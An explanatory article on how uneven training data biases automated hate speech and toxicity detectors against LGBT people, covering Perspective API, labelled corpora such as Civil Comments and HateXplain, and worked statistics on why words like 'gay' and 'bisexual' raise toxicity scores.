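# Bias against LGBT people in automated hate speech detection: how uneven training data shapes what models flag

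## How automated hate speech detection works and how it can fail LGBT people

Automated hate speech detection uses software to find posts that attack people for a characteristic such as race, religion, disability, sexual orientation or gender identity. Social networks, newspapers with comment sections and gaming platforms use it, mostly because people write far more than moderators can read. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, mentions hundreds of billions of pieces of content in a single quarter in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). The software, called a detector, takes in a text and returns a label (hateful or not) or a score.

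Hate speech detectors learn from examples that people have labelled. Some groups appear often in these examples, some rarely, and some almost only as targets of abuse. For LGBT people, this can lead a detector to flag a harmless post because it contains the word "gay", or to miss real abuse because it learned from too few examples of that kind. It is hard to tell how much of the problem comes from uneven examples and how much from careless labelling, disagreement over what counts as hate, or poor measurement.

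### From a post to a decision

The best-documented detector is Perspective API, a web service that Google's Jigsaw unit launched in 2017. It scores comments for "toxicity", which is broader than hate speech and includes mere rudeness. In *The fabrics of machine moderation*, Rieder and Skop (2021) used interviews, documentation and code to reconstruct how Jigsaw built it.

Building a hate speech detector starts with a collection of texts called the training corpus. Jigsaw took some of its texts from Wikipedia talk pages, where editors argue over articles. Whoever picks the source also determines, usually without meaning to, how often the corpus mentions gay or transgender people and in what contexts.

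Then people label the texts. Jigsaw paid crowd workers to rate each comment on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic". At least ten workers rated each comment, without seeing the conversation around it. The instructions described a toxic comment as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, or otherwise somewhat likely to make someone leave a discussion. Jigsaw merged the ratings into a single label. If a majority vote decides the label, a comment that six out of ten raters call toxic gets the same label as one that all ten call toxic. Labels can also come from moderators' routine work. *The New York Times* gave Jigsaw 16 million comments that its moderators had already handled.

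Software turns each word into a long list of numbers, with similar lists for words used in similar ways. A neural network takes in these lists and produces a score, and training adjusts the network until its scores come close to the human labels. The network can learn to associate the word "gay" with toxicity without anyone writing a rule about it. If the word appears mostly in comments that raters marked toxic, raising the score whenever it appears reduces errors on the training data, so training moves the network in that direction unless other examples counteract this.

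The finished detector gives any new text a score between 0 and 1. Jigsaw describes this as the likelihood that a reader would find the comment toxic, so a score of 0.9 is supposed to mean that a comment is more likely to be toxic than one scoring 0.6, not that it is worse. Even that reading is questionable because, as Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Jigsaw normalised the scores against a set of comments in which half were toxic, which is not true of any real comment section. In one test sample of Wikipedia comments, the base rate, meaning the share of all texts that are abusive, was 9.6%. If a score of 0.7 meant a 70% chance of toxicity in the half-toxic set, it would mean only about a 20% chance in the Wikipedia sample.

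To act on a score, someone has to choose a threshold, the score above which a text is flagged. Researchers have often used 0.7 for Perspective, frequently without reporting it. Meta says that one of its models predicts whether a post is hate speech, and a separate system then decides whether to delete it, demote it (show it to fewer people) or send it to a human reviewer. Meta (2022) adds that its technology learns from the reviewers' decisions. This process probably corrects wrongful flags more readily than missed hate speech, because a hateful post that nobody flags or reports never reaches a reviewer.

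### Two sentences, two errors

A detector that flags the harmless sentence "I am a gay man" has made a false positive. One that passes the hateful sentence "Transgender people are gross and universally terrible" has made a false negative. The hateful sentence fills in a test template from *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, by Jigsaw researchers Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017). The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that a detector flags, so a detector that flags 50 of 1,000 harmless posts has a rate of 5%. The false negative rate is the share of hateful texts that it misses, so a detector that misses 30 of 100 hateful posts has a rate of 30%. Too many false positives is informally called over-flagging, and too many false negatives is called under-flagging.

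Suppose the detector scores the gay man's harmless sentence 0.75 and the abusive one 0.60. A threshold of 0.7 gets both wrong. Lowering it to 0.5 catches the abuse but still flags the harmless sentence, while raising it to 0.8 clears the harmless sentence but still misses the abuse. No threshold can get both right, because the harmless sentence scores higher than the abusive one. If the harmless sentence had scored 0.40, a threshold of 0.5 would have worked. So changing the threshold fixes some failures, but others require a different detector.

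Real models have also given harmless sentences high scores. Dixon and colleagues report that early versions of their model gave "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score, which they attribute to the contexts in which "gay" appeared in the training data. Fortune (2017) reported Engadget's finding that Perspective rated "I am a gay black woman" 87% toxic. *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (2020) reports that "I am a man" scored 0.20 in August 2017.

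A false positive can deprive the writer of a post, sometimes an account, and with it an audience or customers. It also deprives others of the chance to read the post, and on a site that removes such comments automatically, it becomes hard to discuss gay life at all. Assigned Media's *Meta has a Censorship Problem* (2026) cites a count by the advocacy group Repro Uncensored of more than fifty LGBTQ+ accounts, many of them businesses and advocacy organisations, that Meta suspended in one week of November 2026. *Leather bars have a bone to pick with Meta's moderation machine* (Jimenez Larios, 2026) reports similar complaints from San Francisco's leather bars. These cases show the harm wrongful enforcement does, but they do not show that a hate speech detector was at fault, since rules on sexual content or a wave of malicious reports could have the same result.

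A false negative harms the people under attack and others like them who come across the attack. Hartmann and colleagues list the harms as damage to mental health, violence, and the silencing of marginalised people. Jigsaw originally built Perspective to address silencing, citing a Pew Research Center survey in which 27% of American internet users had decided against posting something after seeing someone harassed. Either error can therefore silence a transgender woman online, because the software may remove what she writes or leave up abuse about her.

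Platforms trade missed abuse against wrongful removals, and outsiders can seldom see how. Early in 2025, after Meta had stopped proactively enforcing all but its most serious rules, it removed or otherwise acted on 3.4 million Facebook posts for hateful content, the lowest figure since 2018, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. Meta said that it was also making far fewer mistakes. It may have made fewer mistakes while letting more abuse through, but these figures don't show how much more, because fewer removals may also reflect changed rules. Meta later claimed that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content. That could still be a large number of posts, since 0.1% of a hundred billion is a hundred million, and an average over all content can hide a much higher rate for posts about one small group.

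### Mention, target and author

A post can mention a group, attack it, or be written by one of its members. People confuse these three properties, but posts often have only some of them. Some of the posts below come from the templates of Dixon and colleagues; the rest are invented.

| Post | Whom it mentions | Whom it attacks | Who wrote it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I am a gay man" | gay men | nobody | a gay man |
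| "Transgender people are gross and universally terrible" | transgender people | transgender people | probably an outsider |
| "I am a gay person and I hate your guts" | gay people | the reader | a gay person, if truthful |
| "Keep that thing away from my kids", under a transgender woman's photo | nobody by name | the woman, as transgender | unknown |
| "A man on the bus told me transgender people are gross" | transgender people | nobody | a transgender woman |
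| "My husband burned the dinner again" | nobody by group | nobody | a gay man |

Perspective scores each text by itself, with no information about who wrote it, whom it addresses or what came before. Of the three relations, only mention is more or less visible in the text. The detector has to infer an attack from the words, and it usually can't determine the author's identity. It can therefore easily miss the fourth post and flag the fifth. The third post is rude, and a toxicity detector ought to flag it, but a researcher who counted it as hate speech against gay people would be wrong about its target. Reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves with pride or affection, are even harder to classify, because their meaning can depend on who the author is.

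This also limits what most of the evidence can show. Dixon and colleagues studied identity terms, words such as "gay" or "transgender" that name a group without being slurs, because developers usually have no demographic information about authors. They define a model as having unintended bias if it performs better on comments containing some of these terms than on comments containing others. This is bias against talk about LGBT people, so it harms LGBT authors to the extent that they write about themselves. It may not affect a gay man complaining about dinner.

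### Three kinds of detector

The oldest of the three kinds still in wide use is a classifier trained on one corpus. Dixon and colleagues used one, a small neural network trained on 127,820 Wikipedia comments. Detoxify, the most popular open alternative to Perspective, is similar. Its makers trained it on comment collections that Jigsaw had released for public competitions, and they warn of bias against vulnerable minorities. Such a classifier is especially well suited to experiments on uneven data because a researcher can examine and count what is in the corpus, change it and train again.

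A website that uses a commercial scoring service sends it text and gets scores back. Jigsaw's Perspective was free, covered 18 languages and at its peak handled 500 million requests a day. OpenAI's moderation service works in much the same way, with thirteen fixed categories. Customers do not see the training data and may not learn when the model changes. Hartmann and colleagues describe a case in which researchers ran a standard set of test prompts through a later version of Perspective, and it rated 49% fewer of them toxic than before. They also conclude that outsiders can measure Perspective's disparities between groups but cannot explain them, because Jigsaw never documented who its raters were or exactly what they rated.

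The newest kind of detector uses a large language model. The operator writes a policy in ordinary prose, and the model judges a post against it. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) describes several of these models. Meta's Llama Guard 3 labels a text safe or unsafe and names one of fourteen hazard categories. Google's ShieldGemma takes a policy and a text and returns the probability that the text violates the policy, and the usual cut-off is 0.5. WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, answers yes or no without naming a category of harm. With some of these models, the operator can change the rules by rewriting a paragraph, without labeling new examples. The forum software company Discourse planned to switch for this reason, after finding that toxicity classifiers flagged far too much on its more easy-going forums.

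A written policy does not remove the influence of training data. A model applying a rule against "demeaning" people interprets the word using associations learned from an enormous body of text that nobody balanced for the purpose. Whether a clear rule overrides those associations is an empirical question, and it is pressing because platforms already use these models widely. By mid-2026 language models had taken over half of the review requests that once went to people at Meta, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised in heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), and the company planned to reach 90% for some kinds of content by the end of the year. Meta says that its new systems make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and find 10% more violations. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports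 employees' complaints that the systems miss nuance and take down posts they should leave alone. Moderation can improve on average while getting worse for one group, so neither Meta's figures nor the employees' complaints show how the change affects LGBT users.

Jigsaw will run Perspective until December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. It stopped taking requests for access or higher usage limits after February 2026, and it offers customers no direct help in moving to another service. Jigsaw's stated reasons are that AI has advanced, demand for a standalone tool has fallen, and its own mission has changed. After the shutdown, researchers will be unable to rerun a decade of published measurements. Hartmann and colleagues have saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million text snippets, which preserves old results but doesn't allow anyone to score new text.

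### A biased model and an unfair use of it

Dixon and colleagues distinguish bias in a model from unfairness in its use, using the example of one flawed detector in three settings. Suppose the detector scores every comment containing "gay" above a set threshold, even harmless ones. A website that automatically removes comments above the threshold treats people who write about gay subjects unfairly. Another website holds all comments for moderators, who read the highest-scoring ones first. Comments containing "gay" may then appear earlier, so any unfairness falls on the other commenters. A website that reviews comments in groups and publishes each group at once may not harm any author.

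Customers have used Perspective in different ways. According to Jigsaw, *The New York Times* used the scores to approve the comments most likely to pass a manual review, so an inflated score for "I am a gay man" would delay the comment rather than delete it. The gaming platform FACEIT warned or banned players based on the score and let them appeal to a human moderator, so the same error could shut someone out until the appeal succeeded. The Spanish newspaper *El País* warned commenters before they posted, which removed nothing, but being told that a description of oneself may be toxic is insulting. Jigsaw's research group, Conversation AI, advised against automated moderation altogether because the models made too many errors, and suggested using them to help moderators choose what to review.

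AI developers also used Perspective to flag and remove text from the data they had gathered to train language models. This filtering doesn't take down anyone's posts, but Hartmann and colleagues argue that it removes a disproportionate share of LGBT content and leaves the resulting models worse at understanding the people who write it. Platforms are now replacing Perspective with language models.

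## What it means for a group to be unevenly represented

Researchers often call a training corpus imbalanced without saying what they counted. One corpus may contain very few attacks on transgender people. Another may contain hundreds of posts about them, most of which are attacks. A third may contain plenty of both attacks and harmless posts, but none in which a transgender woman describes her week. A corpus can have any one of these problems without the others, and they may cause different errors.

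### Volume, abuse rate and range of uses

Group volume is the number of abusive texts in a corpus that are aimed at a group. The abuse rate is the share of texts mentioning the group that annotators labelled abusive. An invented corpus of 10,000 posts shows how the two can vary separately. In it, 610 posts mention one of three groups, no post mentions more than one, and every hateful post that mentions a group attacks that group.

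| Group | Posts mentioning it | Hateful posts (group volume) | Harmless posts | Abuse rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| B | 10 | 6 | 4 | 60% |
| C | 500 | 50 | 450 | 10% |

A and B have the same abuse rate, but A has ten times B's volume, so if a detector treats them differently, the likely reason is volume. A and C have similar volumes, but A's abuse rate is six times C's, so the abuse rate is the likely reason for any difference in how the detector treats them. This second comparison is a little less clear, because C also has five times as many mentions as A.

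Suppose that 384 of the remaining 9,390 posts are also hateful, which brings the total to 500 hateful posts and the base rate to 5%. The best estimate of the chance that a post is hateful, given only that it mentions A, would be 60%, twelve times the base rate. For C, it would be 10%. A real detector also uses the rest of the post, but training will probably still raise the scores of harmless posts that name A.

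Volume matters because a detector learns what an attack looks like from examples, and it has 60 examples of attacks on A but only six on B. People who attack B may use a dozen insults that nobody uses against A, and six posts can't contain many of them.

A high abuse rate is likely to produce over-flagging, and a low volume is likely to produce under-flagging. A detector trained on the invented corpus is therefore likely to flag harmless posts about A, miss attacks on B, and do reasonably well on C. Its treatment of harmless posts about B is harder to predict. B's abuse rate is as high as A's, but ten posts out of 10,000 have little effect on training, so the detector may never learn to treat the group's name as a sign of abuse.

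The number of posts about a group and the share that are abusive don't show the range of uses a corpus covers, such as self-descriptions, news reports, reclaimed slurs and coded insults. Suppose a corpus has 40 harmless and 60 hateful posts about group A, and all the harmless ones are news reports about one court case. The training data then contains no harmless "I am an A", and all its short, informal posts about A are abusive. If all 60 hateful posts contain the same slur, an attack that uses a euphemism will be unfamiliar to the detector. Swapping 20 of the news reports for 20 self-descriptions would change neither the number of posts nor the abuse rate, but it might change how the detector scores the next self-description. Majumdar, Chen and colleagues (2025) had a similar concern when they merged twelve English datasets for *Evaluating LLMs for Detecting Demographic-Targeted Social Bias*.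 They included harmless sentences that name groups, so that a model could not pass their test by treating every identity term as a sign of bias.

### How corpora become uneven

Hateful posts are rare, so labelling random posts is an inefficient way to find them. If one post in 1,000 were hateful, annotators would find only about ten in 10,000 random posts, across all target groups. *Disentangling Hate Across Target Identities* (Jin, Wanner and Koya, 2024) gives this rarity as the reason researchers have collected most hate speech corpora by keyword search, which favours explicit hate. The exact share collected this way is hard to check. *The Unseen Targets of Hate* (Yu, Sen and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 492 datasets published by March 2022 and found an explicit collection procedure for only 170. Of these, 57 used random sampling at least in part and 52 used lists of keywords.

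Keyword search can distort volume, abuse rate and range of uses all at once. Suppose that 10,000 posts on a platform mention group A and that 100 of them, or 1%, are hateful. A researcher searches for a list of slurs against A. The slurs appear in 60 of the hateful posts and in 40 harmless ones, where people quote an insult they received or use the slur affectionately among themselves. The search returns these 100 posts, which match the row for A in the invented corpus. Their abuse rate is 60%, compared with 1% on the platform. The search misses the other 40 hateful posts, which contain none of the listed slurs, and 9,860 harmless posts, probably including every plain "I am an A".

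In *Sociocultural Considerations in Monitoring Anti-LGBTQ+ Content on Social Media*, Wong (2024) worries about omitting posts like those 40. Wong argues that searching for anti-LGBTQ+ slurs encourages models to rely too heavily on them, so they may miss abuse that contains no slurs.

Researchers also collect posts from places where they expect a lot of hate. Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) built the corpus *HateXplain* by searching for a combined list of terms on Twitter and on Gab, a lightly moderated social network popular with the far right. Annotators judged 8% of the tweets hateful (708 of 9,055), compared with 47% of the Gab posts (5,227 of 11,093). Gab supplied 88% of the hateful posts, while Twitter supplied 74% of the posts that annotators judged normal. A detector trained on this mixture can reduce its errors partly by learning differences in style between Gab and Twitter that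 have nothing to do with hate.

The choice of source also affects which groups the hate in a corpus targets. Yu and colleagues searched 15 English corpora for words associated with each kind of target. Words for sexuality appeared in 23% of the hateful posts in a Twitter corpus collected by searching for slurs and profanities, and in 7% of the abusive comments in a Wikipedia corpus. They appeared in only 2% of the hateful posts from a white supremacist forum, where words for race appeared in 27%. These figures are rough, since the word list had found the right target in 21 of the 33 matches that the researchers checked by hand. A word list also counts anti-gay slurs used as insults against straight people.

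Some unevenness comes from good intentions. Chakravarthi, Priyadharshini and colleagues (2021) took the YouTube comments in their *Dataset for Identification of Homophobia and Transophobia in Multilingual YouTube Comments* from explanatory videos, news channels and prank videos. They left out comments on LGBT people's own coming-out stories because these contained personal information. Their reason was sound, but coming-out stories are probably where viewers are most likely to write harmlessly about being gay or transgender themselves.

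### Why many corpora do not record the target

To measure group volume, a researcher needs to know whom each abusive post attacks, and to measure the abuse rate, also which harmless posts mention the group. Many datasets provide neither. Of the 492 datasets that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 178 (36%) specified no target group, and only 110 (22%) covered sexuality.

In seven of the 15 corpora that Yu and colleagues examined closely, the makers named target groups when they defined hate but did not label which groups the posts attacked. Annotators often saw the groups in their instructions but only had to answer whether a post was hateful. Yu and colleagues suspect that the makers wanted to save time and money, and saw little need for more detail because many benchmarks and competitions ask only for a yes or a no. Three other corpora covered abuse or toxicity in general, so their makers had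 no particular target in mind.

Without these labels, it is hard to find out why a detector fails. Jin and colleagues found that a detector trained on one such corpus of 80,000 tweets missed much of the abuse aimed at several groups. They suspected that those groups were poorly represented in the tweets, but could not confirm this because the corpus's creators had not reported how many tweets targeted each group. Searching the tweets for identity terms would have given only a rough answer. A search for "gay", for example, misses a comment about same-sex marriage and does not distinguish attacks from mentions.

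Some corpora record the targeted group for only some posts. Annotators of the Gab Hate Corpus marked a target only if they judged a post hateful, so Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022) could use only 7,801 of its 27,665 posts in *Targeted Identity Group Prediction in Hate Speech Corpora*. A researcher can count the attacks on gay people in such a corpus, but can't calculate what share of the posts about them are abusive, because nobody marked the harmless ones. *Multilingual and Multi-Aspect Hate Speech Analysis* (2019) introduced a corpus whose annotators had to pick the one group that each tweet affected most. If a tweet attacked someone for being both gay and Muslim, the annotator had to leave out one of the two.

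### What four corpora contain

Even when a corpus records targets, it can be hard to find out how many of its texts concern LGBT people. Four English or partly English corpora illustrate the problem. Civil Comments contains comments, mostly on news articles, that Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) of Jigsaw labelled and described in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*. Measuring Hate Speech, from the University of California, Berkeley, contains comments from Reddit, Twitter and YouTube. The other two are HateXplain and the YouTube corpus of Chakravarthi and colleagues.

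| Corpus | Size | LGBT categories | Published LGBT counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | 1,804,875 comments | gay and lesbian together; bisexual; transgender | 10,997 gay or lesbian, 28.38% of them toxic; 2,499 transgender, 21.29% of them toxic |
| Measuring Hate Speech | 39,565 comments after quality checks | gay; lesbian; bisexual; transgender women; transgender men; transgender, unspecified; non-binary | charts only |
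| HateXplain | 20,148 posts | "homosexual" only | at least 100 posts; no exact figure |
| YouTube corpus | 15,141 comments in English, Tamil and a mixture of the two | homophobic; transphobic | 1,464 homophobic; 430 transphobic |

Raters judged 8% of all comments in the Civil Comments corpus toxic, so comments that mention gay or lesbian people are about three and a half times as likely to be toxic as comments in general. By the definitions above, that is a high abuse rate. The percentages imply about 3,100 toxic comments that mention gay or lesbian people and about 530 that mention transgender people. These counts only approximate group volumes, because raters marked the identities a comment referred to, whether or not it attacked them. A comment that insults a politician for opposing gay marriage could be among the 3,100. Raters also checked only about 450,000 comments for identities, so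 mentions in the rest went uncounted. Jigsaw selected some of the checked comments using a model it had trained to find identity content, so the kinds of mention the model recognised easily are probably overrepresented.

A higher abuse rate among comments that mention a group doesn't necessarily mean that the group attracts more abuse. Raters judged 22.77% of comments mentioning heterosexual people toxic, slightly more than for transgender people, but heterosexual people are unlikely to attract more abuse. A more plausible explanation is that commenters seldom mention heterosexuality except in arguments about sexuality, which get heated. Borkan and colleagues also offered raters a "bisexual" option, but their published counts omit it.

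**Measuring Hate Speech** has the most detailed categories of the four corpora. Annotators marked the groups that each comment was "directed at or about", in supportive comments as well as hostile ones. This makes it possible to calculate an abuse rate, but "target" here includes groups that are not under attack. Sachdeva and colleagues report that sexual orientation is the third most common of the eight broad categories, after gender and race, and that comments about transgender people are roughly as common as comments about men. They show the shares in charts without giving counts, and they merged the transgender options into one for their experiments.

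*A Target-Aware Analysis of Data Augmentation for Hate Speech Detection* (Casula and Tonelli, 2024) combined the annotators' answers into one label per post, leaving 35,243 posts, 9,046 of them hateful. Only 48 had no identity group attached. Training on this corpus exposes a detector to many comments about groups, good and bad, but almost none of the ordinary conversation that fills most comment sections.

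For HateXplain, Mathew and colleagues removed sexual orientation and gender categories that came up too seldom, and analysed only communities that appeared in at least 100 posts. That left "heterosexual" and "homosexual" for orientation, and men and women for gender. Researchers therefore can't use these labels to check how well a detector handles abuse of transgender or bisexual people. Lesbians have no category of their own either, and one example post in the paper insults lesbians but has "Gay" as its recorded target. Gay people were among the three most frequent targets of posts that annotators labelled offensive, but not of those they labelled hateful.

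In a correction, Mathew and colleagues say that the published version of their HateXplain paper wrongly mentioned an LGBTQ category. *Hate Speech Targets Detection in Parler using BERT* (2023) repeats the error, listing "LGBT" as one of the four largest groups in HateXplain. A reader could reasonably conclude that a detector trained on the corpus had learned about abuse of transgender people from labelled examples, but the corpus has no label for them. This still matters because researchers continue to use these corpora. *Bi-Attention HateXplain* (2026) trains and tests a new detector on HateXplain, and *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* (2026) analyses Measuring Hate Speech.

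A corpus built to detect homophobia and transphobia can still contain few examples of either. Chakravarthi and colleagues' corpus of YouTube comments includes 4,946 in English, of which 276 are homophobic and 13 are transphobic. Only two of the 13 are threats. Of the 4,161 Tamil comments, 723 are homophobic and 233 are transphobic, so volume can differ greatly between languages in the same corpus. Chakravarthi and colleagues counted abuse of lesbians and bisexual people as homophobia. They also labelled supportive comments, including 486 in English that argue against homophobia or transphobia and 687 that offer encouragement. With these, the corpus covers a wider range of uses than a collection built around slurs.

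Thirteen examples are too few to train or test on. Wong set aside 5% of the English comments for testing, a share that would contain less than one transphobic comment on average. Wong then merged the homophobic and transphobic comments into a single category because the classes were so uneven. This makes training easier, but the detector could miss every transphobic comment and still get a good score.

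Combining several corpora would give larger numbers, but their categories don't match. Yoder, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity*, pooled four corpora and kept only groups with at least 900 hateful posts. To do so, they merged labels such as "trans men" into a single group of "LGBTQ+ people". Majumdar and colleagues instead moved abuse of transgender people from the sexual orientation category to the gender category, which also includes sexism and bias against pregnant people. Both choices are defensible, but neither produces a separate count for transgender people. That count matters because hateful language often differs by target. Yoder and colleagues found that it often reflects stereotypes and histories specific to the group under attack, and Chakravarthi and colleagues list quite different insults for gay and for transgender people.

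### Does a corpus that mirrors real abuse count as imbalanced?

Suppose that 60% of the posts mentioning group A on some platform really are hateful. A researcher who samples posts at random, without searching for slurs or seeking out a hostile forum, gets the row for A in the invented corpus. Whether this corpus is imbalanced depends on the standard of comparison. It represents the platform accurately, but the groups in it still differ in volume and abuse rate, and a detector learns from those differences in the same way whether they come from the platform or from the sampling.

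Training data can reflect a platform accurately and still lead a detector to flag harmless posts. If a detector flags every post that mentions A, it is right 60 times and wrong 40 times. If it never flags such posts, it is wrong 60 times. Flagging them all makes fewer errors in total, but it gives harmless posts about A a false positive rate of 100%. A good detector will use the rest of the sentence and do much better than this, but the imbalance still pushes it toward flagging posts that mention A. The resulting false positives affect people who write harmlessly about A, on a platform where they already have to read a lot of abuse.

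The rule does far more damage if someone uses the detector on a site where hateful mentions of A are rarer. On a support forum where 1,000 posts mention A and ten of them are hateful, the same rule would flag 990 harmless posts. So a corpus can represent one site accurately and badly misrepresent another, and developers often train a detector on one site's comments and use it on another's.

Collecting more data in the same proportions helps with low volume, at added cost, but doesn't change the abuse rate. A random sample ten times as large would contain about 100 posts mentioning B, as many as A had in the smaller sample, but 60% of them would still be hateful. Lowering that rate requires adding harmless posts about the group or removing hateful ones, which makes the corpus a less accurate picture of the platform.

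It is also unclear whether a corpus should represent comments before or after moderation. In the YouTube corpus, 5.8% of the English comments are homophobic or transphobic, compared with 23% of the Tamil ones. Chakravarthi and colleagues suggest that YouTube may already have deleted or blocked many such comments in English. If so, the English part of the corpus shows what people see after moderation, while a detector has to deal with what people write before it. The corpus would then be most likely to lack the abuse that YouTube's systems catch most reliably.

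Yu and colleagues doubt that anyone can determine an ideal ratio of targets, and instead ask that a dataset accurately represent the groups it claims to cover. The benchmark *SoftHateBench* (2026) keeps what it calls "natural frequency imbalances" between its 28 target groups but includes at least 20 samples of each, so that no group disappears, as the rarer groups did from HateXplain. But with only 20 samples, one more missed post would raise a group's false negative rate by five percentage points.

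## Over-flagging: how the word "gay" becomes evidence of abuse

Dixon and colleagues trained their detector on Wikipedia comments. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments, so a comment containing it was about six times as likely to be toxic as the average comment. Much of the difference probably comes from people who use "gay" as an all-purpose insult, often against someone who isn't gay. But the training data doesn't record why raters found a comment toxic, so a detector can easily learn to treat the word itself as a sign of toxicity.

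### What a word-counting model would infer

Consider a very simple model that knows how often each word appears in toxic comments and in comments overall, and nothing else. To estimate the chance that a comment containing "gay" is toxic, it can use Bayes' rule, which also requires the base rate. If the training corpus had the same 9.6% base rate as the test set of Dixon and colleagues, the calculation is:

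P(toxic | "gay") = P("gay" | toxic) × P(toxic) / P("gay") = 0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 = 0.576

So about 58% of the comments containing "gay" are toxic, six times the base rate.

Odds make it easier to see how much the word "gay" raises the chance that a comment is toxic. The odds that a random comment is toxic are about 1 to 9.4. "Gay" appears in 3% of toxic comments and, by subtraction, in about 0.23% of harmless ones, so it is about 13 times as common in toxic comments. Statisticians call this number the likelihood ratio. Multiplying the odds by 13 gives about 1.4 to 1, which is 58% again.

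A model that treats words as independent multiplies the likelihood ratios of all the words in a comment. If the other words in "I am a gay man" are equally common in toxic and harmless comments, the estimate stays at 58%, which is enough to flag the sentence at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.7. The rest of the sentence would have to be 13 times as common in harmless comments as in toxic ones to bring the estimate back down to the base rate.

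The table below applies the same calculation to other terms. The first two columns of figures come from Dixon and colleagues, and the rest follow from those percentages, the 9.6% base rate and the corpus size of 127,820 comments.

| Term | Share of toxic comments containing it | Share of all comments containing it | Toxic comments containing it | All comments containing it | Chance that a comment containing it is toxic | Likelihood ratio |
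|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.50% | 368 | 639 | 58% | 13 |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 37 | 77 | 48% | 8.7 |
| homosexual | 0.80% | 0.20% | 98 | 256 | 38% | 5.9 |
| lesbian | 0.10% | 0.04% | 12 | 51 | 24% | 3.0 |
| transgender | 0.04% | 0.02% | 5 | 26 | 19% | 2.2 |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 2 | 38 | 6% | 0.6 |
| bisexual | 0.01% | 0.03% | 1 | 38 | 3% | 0.3 |

These figures are approximate because Dixon and colleagues rounded their percentages. The 3% for "gay" could be anything from 2.5% to 3.5%, which would put the chance of toxicity between about 48% and 68%. Changing the assumed base rate to 8% would give 48%, and changing it to 12% would give 72%. Under any of these assumptions, "gay" is strong evidence of toxicity for a model that only counts words.

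Among identity terms in the training comments, the imbalance toward toxic labels was by far the worst for words about gay people. Of the 13 terms that Dixon and colleagues list, "gay" is the only one for which more than half of the comments containing it were labeled toxic. The share was 19% for "Muslim", 12% for "white" and 11% for "black", the last two barely above the base rate. These published frequencies don't support the claim in Google's *Pinpointing the Bias*, a page from a machine learning course, that most training comments containing identity terms for race, religion and gender were labeled toxic.

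### What five examples can teach

The corpus contained roughly 370 toxic and 270 harmless comments with the word "gay", but only about five toxic and 21 harmless comments with the word "transgender". A model therefore has good grounds for associating "gay" with toxicity, but very weak grounds for associating "transgender" with anything. If those 26 comments were a random sample of what people write, the true share of toxic comments among those with the word "transgender" could be anywhere from about 8% to 38% (a 95% confidence interval), a range that includes the base rate. If raters had judged one of the five toxic comments harmless, the estimate would have dropped from 19% to 15%.

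Five comments can't contain much variety either, and one editor could have written all of them. A neural network has enough parameters to memorise incidental details of five comments, such as an unusual spelling, without learning anything that helps it classify new ones. The 21 harmless comments probably also leave out many ordinary uses of the word, perhaps including "I am transgender".

If a detector learned about each word separately, it would have a firm association for "gay" and hardly any for "transgender". Scores from Perspective don't follow this pattern neatly. Jigsaw reported a score of 0.82 for a harmless sentence about a gay and lesbian film festival and 0.52 for one about being transgender. A guide for TensorFlow, Google's machine learning library, gives 0.51 for "I am a lesbian". Perspective also learned from comments outside Wikipedia, so these scores alone can't show how the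 network handled rare words. "Bisexual" is a better test because, based on the counts, the detector should treat it as a sign of a harmless comment.

### The puzzle of "bisexual"

Dixon and colleagues tested their model on invented sentences that differed only in the identity term, and charted the false positive rate for each of 50 terms. "Bisexual" comes second in the chart, after "queer" and ahead of "transgender", "lesbian", "gay" and "homosexual". They don't say how they ordered the terms, but the order probably runs from the highest rate to the lowest. The terms appear in a different order in the charts of false negatives and overall accuracy, which suggests that the values determine the order. If the false positive chart ran from lowest to highest, "gay", their main example of the problem, would have one of the lowest rates, and "Japanese" one of the highest.

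The model seems to have flagged harmless sentences about bisexual people unusually often, even though "bisexual" was rarer in toxic comments than in the corpus as a whole. This is partly because the corpus contained too few examples to establish that the word was harmless. If "bisexual" had no connection with toxicity, a random sample of 38 comments would contain at most one toxic comment about one time in nine. The counts provide little evidence for lowering the word's score and none for raising it.

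The most plausible reason for the high score is that the network learned about "bisexual" from other words. Conversation AI's *Unintended Bias Analysis*, the code that accompanies the experiment, trains its networks with GloVe vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent words, computed beforehand from billions of words of other text. "Bisexual" appears in many of the same contexts as "gay" and "lesbian", so its list should resemble theirs. When training raises the score for "gay", it also raises the score for words with similar lists.

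An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a simple model learns that "gay" multiplies the odds of toxicity by 13, and that "bisexual" inherits 80% of that effect, measured on the logarithmic scale on which such models add up evidence. "Bisexual" would then multiply the odds by about 7.8, and the model would estimate a 45% chance that a comment containing it is toxic, compared with 3% based on the counts for "bisexual" alone.

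Other parts of the chart fit this explanation. "Muslim" and "transgender" have the same 19% chance of toxicity in the frequency table, but "transgender" comes third in the chart and "muslim" 29th. A model that relied on each word's own counts would have treated them alike. "Trans" comes only 27th, although it often means the same as "transgender". That could be because "trans" also appears in phrases such as "trans fats", which would make its vector less like the one for "gay". "Gay" comes only fifth, despite having the strongest association with toxicity. The network may have learned some of the word's ordinary uses from the roughly 270 harmless comments that contained it, while "bisexual" could pick up the association with toxicity through its similar vector but less of the correction. This evidence is circumstantial, since Dixon and colleagues did not train the same network without the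 vectors to see whether "bisexual" would move down the chart.

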